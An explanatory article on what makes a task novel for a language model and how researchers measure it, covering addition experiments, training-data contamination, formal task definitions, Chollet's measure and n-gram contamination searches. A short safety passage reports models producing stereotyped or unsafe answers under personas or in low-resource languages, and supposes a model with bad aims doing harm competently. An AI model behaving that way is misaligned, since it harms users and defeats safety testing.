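# Task novelty for language models: how to define it and how to measure it

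## Why it matters whether a model has seen a task before

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, which it learns to do by training on an enormous quantity of existing text. A task is novel for the model if no problems of that kind occurred in the training data. This is hard to check because the training data of a current model run to trillions of words, and most developers keep them private. Novelty still matters because correct answers to familiar and unfamiliar problems are evidence of different abilities.

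### Three routes to the same sum

A model that answers 85 when given 47 + 38 could have reached the answer in at least three ways. It may have reproduced the line "47 + 38 = 85" from its training text. It may have learned a procedure that always carries at ten, and so works only for ordinary decimal numbers. Or it may have learned a general procedure that adds each column and carries whenever the total reaches the base, which would work equally well in base 9. Testing it on more two-digit decimal sums would not show which one it used, because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and a model could get them all right in any of the three ways.

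A model can't rely on recalled answers to add long numbers. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of twenty-digit numbers, far more than any training text could hold, so a model that adds them reliably must be computing something. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading 2025 models on adding pairs of long numbers and found that they did poorly as the numbers got longer. In most of their errors, the models either misaligned the columns of the two numbers or got the carry wrong in a column where the digits sum to 9 or 10. These two kinds of error made up 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They look like mistakes in carrying out a procedure, which is some evidence that the models were using one.

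A procedure can also be narrower than it looks. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes an example in addition. People add from right to left, so they know each carry when they need it. Language models write from left to right and have to choose the first digit before they have worked out the carries. The models in these experiments looked only one column ahead. With two numbers, the next column usually determines the carry. It fails to do so only when its digits sum to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. With four numbers, the carry from further right can be as large as 3, and the next column is not enough to determine the carry three times in ten. In 147 + 245 + 312 + 104 = 808, the tens digits sum to 9, and only the units column shows that the hundreds need a carry. A tester who tried only pairs of numbers would see a model that adds fairly well and would have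 little reason to suspect the limit.

Researchers have also looked inside models for the procedure they use to add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them with the "Clock" algorithm, which is hard to explain as pure recall. But *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that models adept at standard addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols, or failed to treat A + B and B + A alike. So at least some models do compute sums, but that doesn't establish how broadly they can apply the procedure.

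### What goes into a model, and who can look

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Much of the corpus comes from the web, and the rest includes code, books, academic papers and encyclopedias.

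*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports pretraining two models, the smaller on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need nearly 190,000 years to read the larger corpus, at three-quarters of a word per token. Other Chinese developers train on a similar scale. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3, and *CypherTurn* (2026) gives 28.5 trillion for Zhipu's GLM-5 and 15.5 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K2.

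After pretraining, the developer trains the model further on example answers, judgements about which answers are better, and practice problems. This stage, called post-training, uses far less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, less than one percent as much.

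Post-training data can matter despite its small size because it can be much more similar to the tests than pretraining data is. The post-training data of SmolLM3, a small open model, includes synthetic questions derived from the training portion of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also includes exercises built on the rules of IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions. Models can also see practice material before post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and post-training, and at least 19% of that mix is synthetic mathematics.

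GSM8K and IFEval are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers use them to compare models. Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems, or equivalents of them, in training data. A model trained on contaminated data has in effect already seen part of the test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that even after the exact questions are removed, paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic variants may remain. Copies also spread, which makes contamination hard to prevent by blocking sources. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) cites an attempt to block the web sources behind MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, that reduced contamination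 with its questions by only 1.5%.

Outsiders need the training data to check directly for contamination, and developers fall into three groups by what they release. The first group, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keeps both the data and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of its main models private. Barolo notes that such companies may disclose the size of the corpus, its main sources or the date when collection stopped, but usually keep its detailed composition secret.

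Developers of a second group of models release the weights but not the data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases up to August 2026. The 27 "open-weight" releases came from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Falcon families, and none described its pretraining data in enough detail for others to reproduce it. All 14 releases in the third group did, including OLMo, Pythia, Apertus, Marin and K2. This split is partly true by definition, since access to data helped determine each model's group. The list is still useful because it shows which models' training data an outsider can inspect, such as OLMo's but not Claude's or GPT's.

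Developers could report how much their training data overlaps with benchmarks without publishing the data, but few do so fully. None of the 41 releases met the audit's criterion for such reporting, though the criterion is strict and some developers publish figures for selected benchmarks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported the same result for 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

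A model can also pick up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Anwar and colleagues mention Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, which used teaching material in its prompt to learn to translate English into Kalamang, a language it had not learned in training. They also mention a model that could add and that learned to multiply once the prompt laid out the full method. It is unclear whether the prompt gave the model a new ability or brought out one it already had. Either way, a model may be able to do a task that was absent from its training data.

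### What depends on the difference

The most immediate consequence is for the reading of benchmark scores. Song and colleagues argue that one score mixes two things, skill at the exam and an ability that transfers to unseen problems, and they write the gap between them as

Δ = s_B − s_0

where s_B is the model's expected score on the benchmark and s_0 is its expected score on an idealised version, as free of contamination as possible. Anyone with access to the model can estimate s_B. Nobody can observe s_0 directly. Two models that both score 80% might have values of s_0 of 78% and 60%, and a league table would show them as equal. Companies use such tables to choose products and investors to choose companies, and the scores enter into governance decisions too.

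There is evidence that the gap is sometimes large enough to notice. Anwar and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Roberts and others tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles. Among problems published before the model's training data ended, GPT-4 did better on the more popular ones. Among newer problems, this relationship disappeared. The more likely explanation is that the training text contained more material about the popular problems. If popular problems were just easier, GPT-4 should have done better on the newer ones too.

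Whether a model has seen a task before also affects forecasts of its performance. Someone who wants to use a model for unfamiliar work, such as accounts in a format peculiar to one firm, needs to know how it will do on problems that no benchmark contains. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a claim about an ability should state what the model can do and over what range of inputs. "The model can add" is incomplete because it gives no range. A tester could check the claim that "the model can add two decimal numbers of up to six digits", which doesn't imply that the model can add longer numbers.

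The range of cases a model can handle may not be the one a person would expect. GPT-4 was markedly worse at a counting task when the right answer was a number less common in text, such as 83, than when it was a common one, such as 100. A person who can count would not have this trouble, so a forecaster who concluded from the model's success at 100 that it could count would have overestimated its accuracy when the answer was 83.

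The same problem arises for safety, where the claims concern situations that are hard to try out beforehand. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and avoid other bad behaviour, then test whether the training worked. If the tests resemble the training, a good result may show only that the model behaves well in familiar settings. Anwar and colleagues found, as of 2024, little evidence that such training carries over to more complex contexts. ChatGPT showed no obvious stereotyping in simple tests but a good deal of it when users asked it to adopt a persona. GPT-4 produced unsafe answers more often in languages with little training text. These are old models and their particular faults may be gone, but that would not make it any safer to infer from a familiar test how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

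Better performance on novel tasks is not always reassuring. Anwar and colleagues observe that a model may do harm by mistake if it reasons badly in new circumstances, but that a model with bad aims may do harm competently if it reasons well in them. Safety assessors need to know which of these risks they are dealing with, and a score on familiar problems is poor evidence for either.

### Finding a task in a mass of text

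Researchers usually cannot tell whether a model has seen a task by listing the tasks in its training corpus. For most models the data are not available. Even where they are, no such list exists, and it is not clear how anyone would make one. Anwar and colleagues discuss this problem in relation to the origins of in-context learning. One theory is that in-context learning depends on the diversity of tasks in the pretraining data. Another is that it depends on "burstiness", roughly the tendency of words to appear in clusters, which researchers could measure in existing text collections. Anwar and colleagues write that there may be no obvious way to track task diversity in unstructured text. They suggest building synthetic corpora, whose contents the experimenter controls, and training models on those instead.

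Addition shows why it can be hard to decide whether a text contains an instance of a task. A page of sums in a workbook clearly does. A restaurant bill, a football league table, or a passage in a novel where a character counts out the rent arguably does too, though none of these is labelled as addition. Whether they count depends on how we define a task, which the next section discusses.

Researchers have two main ways of working without such a list. One is to search the training text for passages that resemble a given test problem. This "fuzzy" search looks for approximate as well as exact matches, comparing either strings of words or meanings. The other is to take a task that models are known to do well, recast it in a form unlikely to occur in training data, and compare the scores on the two versions. Researchers may change a rule so that the correct answers change, such as moving addition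 from base 10 to base 9, or they may keep the underlying problem and replace its names, letters or notation.

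## What counts as a task, and what counts as new

Whether totaling a restaurant bill is an instance of the addition task depends on how that task is defined. Researchers who test language models on unfamiliar problems have proposed formal definitions of a task, and two of these definitions divide problems in usefully different ways.

### Two definitions of a task

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, treat a task as a function that takes inputs to outputs under stated conditions. They write it as

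f_w : X → Y

where X is the set of inputs, Y is the set of outputs and w is the set of conditions, which they call a world model. For addition, w includes the number base. If the input is 27 + 62, the correct output is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. (In base 9 the units, 7 and 2, make a full nine, so the column holds 0 and a 1 carries over. The same then happens in the next column.)

The "default world" is the set of conditions behind most instances of a task in existing text, so for addition it includes base 10. Wu and colleagues built tests that keep f the same and change w. They note that addition in base 9 is not a new idea, and they don't guarantee that their variants are absent from every training corpus.

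Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, define a task as a pair of probability distributions:

τ = ⟨π, ρ⟩

Here π gives the probability of each prompt, and ρ gives the probability of each response to a given prompt. If the task is to judge film reviews, π gives the probability of each review, and ρ assigns most of the probability to "positive" for a favourable review and to "negative" for a hostile one.

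The definitions disagree about some cases. Two-digit and twenty-digit sums follow the same rule, so they can belong to one function f_w with a large X. Under the second definition they are two tasks, because they come from different prompt distributions. Writing the numbers in invented symbols also changes π and so makes a new task, even though the sums are the same. The second definition allows several acceptable answers, which a task like translation needs. But read strictly, it would say that two workbooks contain different tasks if a third of the sums involve carrying in one and half do in the other. Nobody would want to distinguish tasks that finely, so anyone who uses the definition also has to decide which differences to ignore.

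### Tasks within reach of combination

Let T_seen be the set of basic tasks that a model saw in pretraining, meaning those for which the pretraining data contain examples of prompts with their responses. Li and colleagues then consider what happens when the response to one task becomes the prompt for another. If τ₂ comes first and τ₁ second, the combined task has the response distribution

ρ₁∘₂(r | p) = Σ_q ρ₁(r | q) · ρ₂(q | p)

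where p is the prompt, r is the final response and the sum runs over every possible intermediate response q. Suppose τ₂ is translating a word into French and τ₁ is giving the first letter of a word. The English word "big" might become "grand" with probability 0.7 and "gros" with probability 0.3. Both begin with g, so the combined task gives "g" with probability 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

Combining the members of T_seen in chains of any length produces a larger set, T_seen*, which is closed under composition. A task can be in T_seen* without being in T_seen. For example, perhaps no page on the web asks for the first letter of a French translation, but a model that has learned to translate into French and to pick out the first letter of a word might manage it. The number of chains grows quickly with their length. A hundred basic tasks give 10,000 chains of two and a million chains of three, though many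 of these make no sense because the output of one task is no use as an input to the next.

Being in T_seen* doesn't mean that a model can do the task. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, work out how errors build up along a chain. In their theory, in-context learning consists of inferring which pretraining task the examples in the prompt came from. A task with zero probability in pretraining can never be the answer to that inference, however many examples the prompt contains. A plan made of K familiar steps gets round this, and their bound on the error of the final answer is

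error ≤ Σ_k [β_k e^(−α_k N) + ε_k]

where N is the number of worked examples. The exponential term reflects the chance of mistaking step k for some other task, and it shrinks as examples accumulate. The term ε_k is the gap between the real model and the idealised one at that step, and more examples need not reduce it. Because errors add up, twenty steps with an error of 1% each could produce an error of up to 20%, and one badly learned step can ruin the result.

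The researchers tried this with a small Llama model on seven-digit addition. One plan used only operations that the model had practised, such as six-digit addition and multiplying by ten. Another used intermediate steps that included seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably. The model did worse with the second plan than when it answered directly. The researchers supplied both plans, and the theory does not cover the separate ability to find a good one.

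Evidence also suggests that skill at the parts of a task only sometimes predicts skill at the whole. In *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) generated tasks by combining simple ones and further trained an older model, T5-base, on each. Success at relations like "father" and "occupation" predicted success at "father's occupation" fairly well, but did not predict success at tasks that processed whole sequences of words. When the researchers retrained all the weights, the model's accuracy averaged 46.9% on simple tasks, 39.5% on combinations of relations and 21.5% on the sequence tasks.

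T_seen* can also become too large to be informative. A computer does any calculation by repeating a few elementary steps. If those steps count as basic tasks and the training text contains examples of each, T_seen* includes practically every calculation. Its size therefore depends heavily on which tasks we call basic.

### What kind of thing is new

A problem can be "unseen" in several senses. Item novelty means that the particular problem was not in the training data, though others of its kind may have been. Almost any sum of two random twenty-digit numbers is novel in this sense. Task novelty means that the kind of problem was absent too, so the task lies outside T_seen. Novelty of combination is a milder form of task novelty, where the task is outside T_seen but inside T_seen*.

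Combinations can also be new within a single task. In one well-known kind of test, a model learns the commands "jump", "run" and "run left", and the tester then asks for "jump left". Succeeding at a new item made of familiar parts, like this one, is weaker evidence of flexibility than succeeding at a new combination of whole tasks.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) makes a related distinction between genuinely novel tasks and those that fall between tasks seen in training. Its experiments use only linear relationships, and the models train on a chosen region of the space of these relationships. The experimenters therefore know exactly which tasks are outside that region, which they couldn't know if the models had trained on web text.

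### Absence, distance and dependence

The simplest standard counts a task as new if the corpus contains no instance of it. Near-copies are an obvious problem for this standard, since a tester could make a math word problem count as new by renaming the person who buys the apples. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) raises the same problem for text that models write, asking whether a passage is novel merely because it does not occur word for word in the pretraining data.

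Researchers can sometimes keep a task out of the training data instead of searching the data for it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained models on English text from before 1931 and tested them on problems in Python, a programming language that dates from the 1990s. The prompts included example functions, and the models had 100 tries at each problem. They solved a few, all by writing one-line programs or slightly modifying an example. In one case the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Python was new to the models, but ciphers that shift letters are ancient, so the problem may not have been. The date filter also let some later material through, and the largest model had picked up some details of the Second World War from it.

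A distance-based standard handles near-copies better. It counts a problem as new if the closest passage in the corpus is different enough from it. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) sets out what this requires: a record of everything the system has encountered (even what it hasn't retained), a function that measures dissimilarity, and a threshold. The function depends on the task, and it can assign zero dissimilarity to two different things if their differences don't matter for that task. For text, the function might compare strings of words or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Each choice of function and threshold gives a different theory of novelty, so any one task has infinitely many such theories.

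A more distant task isn't necessarily harder, either. Boult and colleagues give the example of a simulated cart that moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They took a controller designed for one strength of gravity or length of pole and tried it with others. By one measure these changes put the controller in a new world, but over a reasonable range it balanced the pole just as well, even though it was working from the wrong values.

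A third standard is dependence on training: would the model still succeed if it had trained without the relevant data? Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, made this into a measure for single documents. Let S be a random subset of the training data, A(S) the model that results from training on it, and M(A(S), x) that model's accuracy at predicting the tokens of document x. Then

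mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

where E is an average over many subsets and training runs. If models that trained on x predict 90% of its tokens and models that didn't predict 30%, then mem(x) is 0.6.

Training new models for each document would be very expensive, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. For any document, about 100 models had trained on it and 300 had not. The document's score is how much better the first group predicts it than the second. An announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. A formulaic news item about stock options scored 0.04, because the data held many near-copies and models could predict it almost as well without training on it. The hardest texts also scored low, since even the models that had trained on them predicted them badly. A low score can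 therefore mean either that models don't need the document to predict it well or that they learn little from it.

Because of the near-copies, removing one document tells us little about a task, so the experimenter has to remove all the relevant data together. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes one such method, Filtered Corpus Training. It compares two otherwise identical models, one of which trains without any sentences of a chosen type, such as those whose subject contains a prepositional phrase ("the keys to the cabinet are here"). A model that never saw such a sentence could still choose "are" over "is" if it had learned that verbs agree with the main noun of the subject, and had learned to identify that noun from phrases elsewhere in the sentence. If its accuracy is hardly lower than the other model's, it has probably generalised.

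Someone still has to decide which data are relevant. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) uses hand-written rules to remove direct evidence about grammar. For words like "himself", the rule removes any sentence that has a word ending in "self" or "selves" with at least two nouns or pronouns before it. The rule errs on the side of removing too much, but it removed only 0.067% of the sentences in one corpus.

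Rules like this can miss a lot of what a model learns from, because a corpus with no instances of a task may still contain a good deal that teaches it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena in small models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they set aside the direct examples and used influence functions, which estimate how strongly each training sentence affects a particular behaviour, to find the 60,000 most influential sentences among the rest. They then retrained the models without those 60,000, leaving the direct examples in place. For every phenomenon, accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 comparable sentences at random, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. The largest falls were mostly in phenomena the models had not learned well to begin with. For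 the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, removing indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of direct examples.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, had to retrain 50 models to check 50 passages, and the models were tiny by current standards. They propose a test that uses only the finished model and compares the probability of a passage's ending after its own beginning with the average probability of that ending after other beginnings. "John Doe" is a likely continuation of many sentences, so a model that writes it after "The murder was committed by" may not have memorised that line. In the largest Llama and OPT models they examined, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an earlier method labelled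 as memorised were common in this way. The new test's score had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, which makes it a useful substitute for passages, but it does not extend in any obvious way to whole tasks.

The standards can give different answers for the same problem. Sums in base 9 probably occur somewhere in web text, so they are not new by the standard of absence. But a model with a general method for adding might still get them right after being retrained without any of them. In that case its success would not depend on having seen them, and they would be new by the standard of dependence. Dependence is closest to what most people want to know when they ask whether a model can "really" do something, but absence is much easier to check.

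### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposes judging a system's success relative to its built-in knowledge and practice. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less of both has generalised more by this measure. Chollet defines a task as a source of situations together with a scoring function, and a system practises on some situations before it faces others.

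The mathematics uses algorithmic complexity. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it has t to work from. Let Sol be the shortest program that is good enough at the task. Three quantities follow, all as fractions of H(Sol):

- Generalisation difficulty, GD = H(Sol | Fit, Start) / H(Sol). Fit is the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice situations, and Start is the system before practice. GD is the share of the solution that remains to be found even with both of these in hand.
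- Priors, P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | Start)] / H(Sol). This is the share of the solution that the system had from the beginning.
- Experience, E = Σ_t [H(Sol | Sys_t) − H(Sol | Sys_t, Data_t)] / H(Sol). Sys_t is the system at step t of its practice and Data_t is what it receives then. E adds up the relevant information that was new to the system at each step, so repetition of something it has already learned adds nothing.

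The intelligence of a system over a chosen range of tasks is then

I = Avg_T [ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C p_C · GD / (P + E)]

where θ_T is the level of skill required on task T, ω_T is the value placed on reaching it, and p_C is the probability of a particular course of practice C that gets the system there. In words, it is skill times the difficulty of generalising, divided by priors plus experience, averaged over the tasks.

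Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose solution is 1,000 bits long. The first starts with 100 bits of the solution, gains 300 from practice and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The second starts with 500 bits and also gains 300 from practice. It faces a difficulty of 0.2, because its starting knowledge covers more of what practice doesn't teach, so its ratio is 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.25.

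Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line, showing that the shortest rule that fits past cases can discard information needed for a new one. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would have classified it correctly.

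Chollet's definition of intelligence is open to dispute, and he does not present it as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether intelligence comes down entirely to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. The more serious problem for novelty is that nobody can calculate the quantities in the definition. No general procedure exists for finding the shortest program. A pretrained language model also starts each new task with whatever it absorbed from its corpus, and there is no known way to work out how many bits of information about base-9 addition a corpus of trillions of tokens supplies.

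Chollet's own benchmark, ARC, is designed to avoid this problem. It consists of puzzles on coloured grids, each with about three worked examples, and assumes only basic knowledge of things like objects, counting and geometry. Of the original 1,000 puzzles, 200 were kept private so that neither the system nor its developer could prepare for them. This controls exposure to those puzzles but doesn't measure it.

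### One problem, several descriptions

There is a difficulty underneath all of this, which better data or faster computers would not remove. It can be put as an argument:

1. A problem falls under many descriptions. The same sum is an instance of "27 + 62 in base 9", of "addition in base 9" and of "addition in any base".
2. Whether the corpus contains instances of the task depends on the description.
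3. Nothing in the corpus settles which description to use.
4. So the question of whether the task is new has no answer until someone chooses a description.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second follows because widening a description keeps all its instances and usually adds many more. For example, every sum in base 9 is also a sum in some base.

| Description | What counts as an earlier instance | Likely verdict |
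|---|---|---|
| 27 + 62 in base 9 | This exact sum | New, or nearly so |
| Addition in base 9 | Any sum in base 9 | Rare |
| Addition in any base | Any ordinary sum | Very familiar |

A task description can be so narrow that almost every problem counts as new, or so wide, as with "answering a question in writing", that no problem does.

The third premise is the most open to question. Labels in training text don't settle which task a problem belongs to, because a label only records how one author grouped the problems. A textbook page headed "Addition in base 9" may be in a chapter titled "Number bases". More examples help only when the candidate rules give different answers. Tong and colleagues point out that the pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris fit both "country to capital" and "country to largest city". Adding Australia–Sydney rules out capitals. But no set of base-9 sums can decide between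 "addition in base 9" and "addition in any base", because every correct base-9 sum fits both.

In practice, researchers often rely on judgement. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) includes guidelines for people who label tasks as familiar or not. Under these guidelines, labelers ask whether a task is likely to appear in existing benchmarks or training data, and they treat standard textbook problems as familiar. Labelers may well agree, but this would be partly because they share a sense of how wide a "problem type" is, which the guidelines don't define.

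### Ways of choosing a description

Treating novelty as a matter of degree, where a problem is closer to or further from what the model has seen, removes the need to decide where one task stops and another starts. But it requires a measure of distance, and different measures put problems in different orders. Changing "27 + 62 in base 10" to "27 + 62 in base 9" alters only a couple of characters but gives a different answer. "Twenty-seven plus sixty-two" looks nothing like "27 + 62" and has the same answer. A measure based on characters would rate the change in wording as larger, while a measure based on rules would rate the change of base as larger, so choosing between them is much the same as choosing a description of the task.

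Another reply is that two problems may belong to one task if the model handles them with the same internal procedure, or learned them from the same data. There is some evidence that such groupings exist. When Dai and colleagues removed the indirect evidence for one grammatical phenomenon, accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on the others. Grouping the phenomena by shared evidence also reproduced three of the five linguists' categories that contained more than one phenomenon. These results came from models with about 67 million parameters, and nobody has comparable groupings for the tasks of a large model.

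Even with a complete map, this reply would imply that a model that generalised to a task had done nothing new. Suppose two models are trained on the same corpus, and one always carries at ten while the other learns a general method. Sums in base 9 would be grouped separately from ordinary sums in the first model and count as new, but the second model would group them together, so base 9 sums would count as familiar because it had generalised. Internal groupings are good evidence about how a model solves problems, but a test of generalisation needs a definition of novelty that doesn't already depend on the outcome.

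The most promising approach is to choose the task description according to the purpose of the question. Someone who suspects that a model recalled an answer should ask whether the exact sum is new, while predicting the model's accuracy on base-9 sums in general requires asking whether addition in base 9 is new. Boult and colleagues' framework takes this approach by always treating dissimilarity as relative to a task and its objectives. They warn that people can misjudge in advance which differences will matter.

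On this view, two people can give opposite answers about whether a task is new to the same model, trained on the same corpus, without either being mistaken. That seems acceptable if they say what they are asking. Some purposes are too vague to determine which description of the task to use. For example, anyone who asks "How will it do on unfamiliar work?" has to say what sort of work they mean. "Addition in base 9 is new to this model" is incomplete for the same reason, but someone with access to the corpus could check the claim that it contains no worked sums in base 9.

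## Searching the training text for matching strings

Anyone who wants to show that a corpus contains no worked sums in base 9 has to search it. The oldest and still most common method is to look for strings (sequences of words or characters) that the training text shares with a test item. This method is best suited to checking item novelty. A search for a particular base-9 sum will find it if the corpus contains it in the same form as the test, but will miss all other base-9 sums.

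### How a search works

The searcher first cleans the test items and the training text so that trivial differences don't hide a match. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI ignored capitalization and punctuation in its search for GPT-3. Cleaning can also create false matches. In one test, GPT-3 had to remove stray symbols from inside a word. Because the search ignored those symbols, it matched 86% of the items, many of them spuriously.

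A program then cuts the text into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n words or tokens. A text of L words contains L − n + 1 of them, so a 20-word item has eight 13-grams: words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14, and so on up to words 8 to 20.

Comparing every item directly with every document would take far too long, so the program needs an index. One option is to index the benchmarks. The program computes a hash, a short number derived from the text, for every n-gram in the benchmarks and stores the hashes in a table. It then reads through the corpus once and looks up each n-gram in the table. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes such a table covering 208 benchmarks. The table is small, but adding another benchmark means reading the whole corpus again.

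The other option is to index the corpus. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them with a binary search, which takes about 45 steps in a corpus of 33 trillion tokens. A suffix array also works for phrases of any length, whereas a table of 13-gram hashes works only for 13-grams. The main drawback is the array's size, which would be about 200 terabytes for that corpus at six bytes per position. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a successor called the FM-index, which compresses the text into a form that a program can search directly.

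Finally, the searcher needs a threshold for how much overlap counts. *Infini-gram mini* takes 50-character substrings from each test item, one starting at each word, and calculates

η = (substrings that occur in the corpus) / (all substrings taken)

It labels an item "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if it is at least 80% and "suspicious" in between.

### The rules developers have used

OpenAI's rule for GPT-3 was much stricter. Before training, OpenAI searched the corpus for 13-word runs from the benchmarks and removed each match along with the surrounding 200 characters. A bug left some matches in place, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so OpenAI checked afterwards which test items still overlapped with the corpus. For most benchmarks, it marked an item as dirty if the item shared even one run of 8 to 13 words with the corpus, with the run length depending on the length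 of the benchmark's items.

For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each item and flagged the item if any of them appeared in the training data. Among the exams covered in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the check flagged 35% of the questions in the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and none of the 400 questions in a bar exam. Sampling reduces the computation needed, but it can miss partial copies. If half of an item's 50-character strings are in the corpus, three independent draws will hit at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If only a tenth of them are, the chance is 27%.

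Other developers required more overlap. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) lists the rules in earlier model reports. Google counted an item as contaminated for its PaLM model if more than 70% of the item's n-grams were in the corpus. Meta's strictest category for Llama 2 required 80% of an item's tokens to be in matching runs of at least ten tokens, but allowed up to four tokens in a run to differ.

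More recent reports mostly use the same methods. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) surveys the reports on nine models, the latest from 2025, and finds that every method the developers named was a form of string matching. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 also mentions a check based on meaning but gives no details. Newer reports often omit the subject or refer readers to an older report.

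Some developers now use string matching as one stage of a longer process. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes scoring each pair of training and test questions on shared runs of 8 and 13 words and on similarity of meaning. If a pair scores high enough on either measure, another language model judges whether the training question reveals the test question.

| Model | Year | What the search looks for |
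|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | One shared run of 8 to 13 words |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Any of three random 50-character strings |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Shared runs of 10 or more tokens, with up to 4 differences |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Shared runs of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | Exact copies, shared substrings and runs of 20 |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | Shared runs of 13, with further steps if there is a match |
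| K2-Horizon | 2026 | Shared runs of 8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 2026 | Shared runs of 8 and 13 words, plus similar meaning |

The range from 8 to 20 suggests that developers haven't settled on how long a shared run should be.

### What one changed word does

Rules that rely on long matching runs can miss a copy if a single word has changed. Suppose the corpus contains a 20-word test item with only its tenth word changed. All eight of the item's 13-grams include the tenth word, so none matches and the overlap falls from 100% to zero.

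Shorter runs survive better. The item has 18 three-word runs, of which only three include the tenth word, so 15 still match. A common way to turn this into a score is the Jaccard similarity, the number of runs that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If all the runs are distinct, the two versions share 15 and each has three of its own, so J = 15/21, or about 0.71. A rule with a cut-off of 0.8, which is common, would still miss the copy.

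Calculating J for every pair of texts in a large collection would be slow, but MinHash estimates it quickly. The program applies a hash function to every run in a text and keeps only the smallest result. Each run that occurs in either text is equally likely to produce the minimum, so the chance that two texts have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with, say, 128 hash functions, and the fraction of results that agree is the estimate of J. For the two versions of the 20-word item, about 91 of the 128 results should agree, and the estimate would typically be within about 0.04 of the true value.

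Jaccard similarity works badly when the texts differ a lot in length. If a web page has 1,000 distinct three-word runs and contains word for word a test item that has 18, J is only 18/1,000, or 0.018. The measure works better for comparing one question with another, or for removing near-identical pages from a corpus. None of the reports in Spiesberger and colleagues' survey mentions using MinHash to look for test items.

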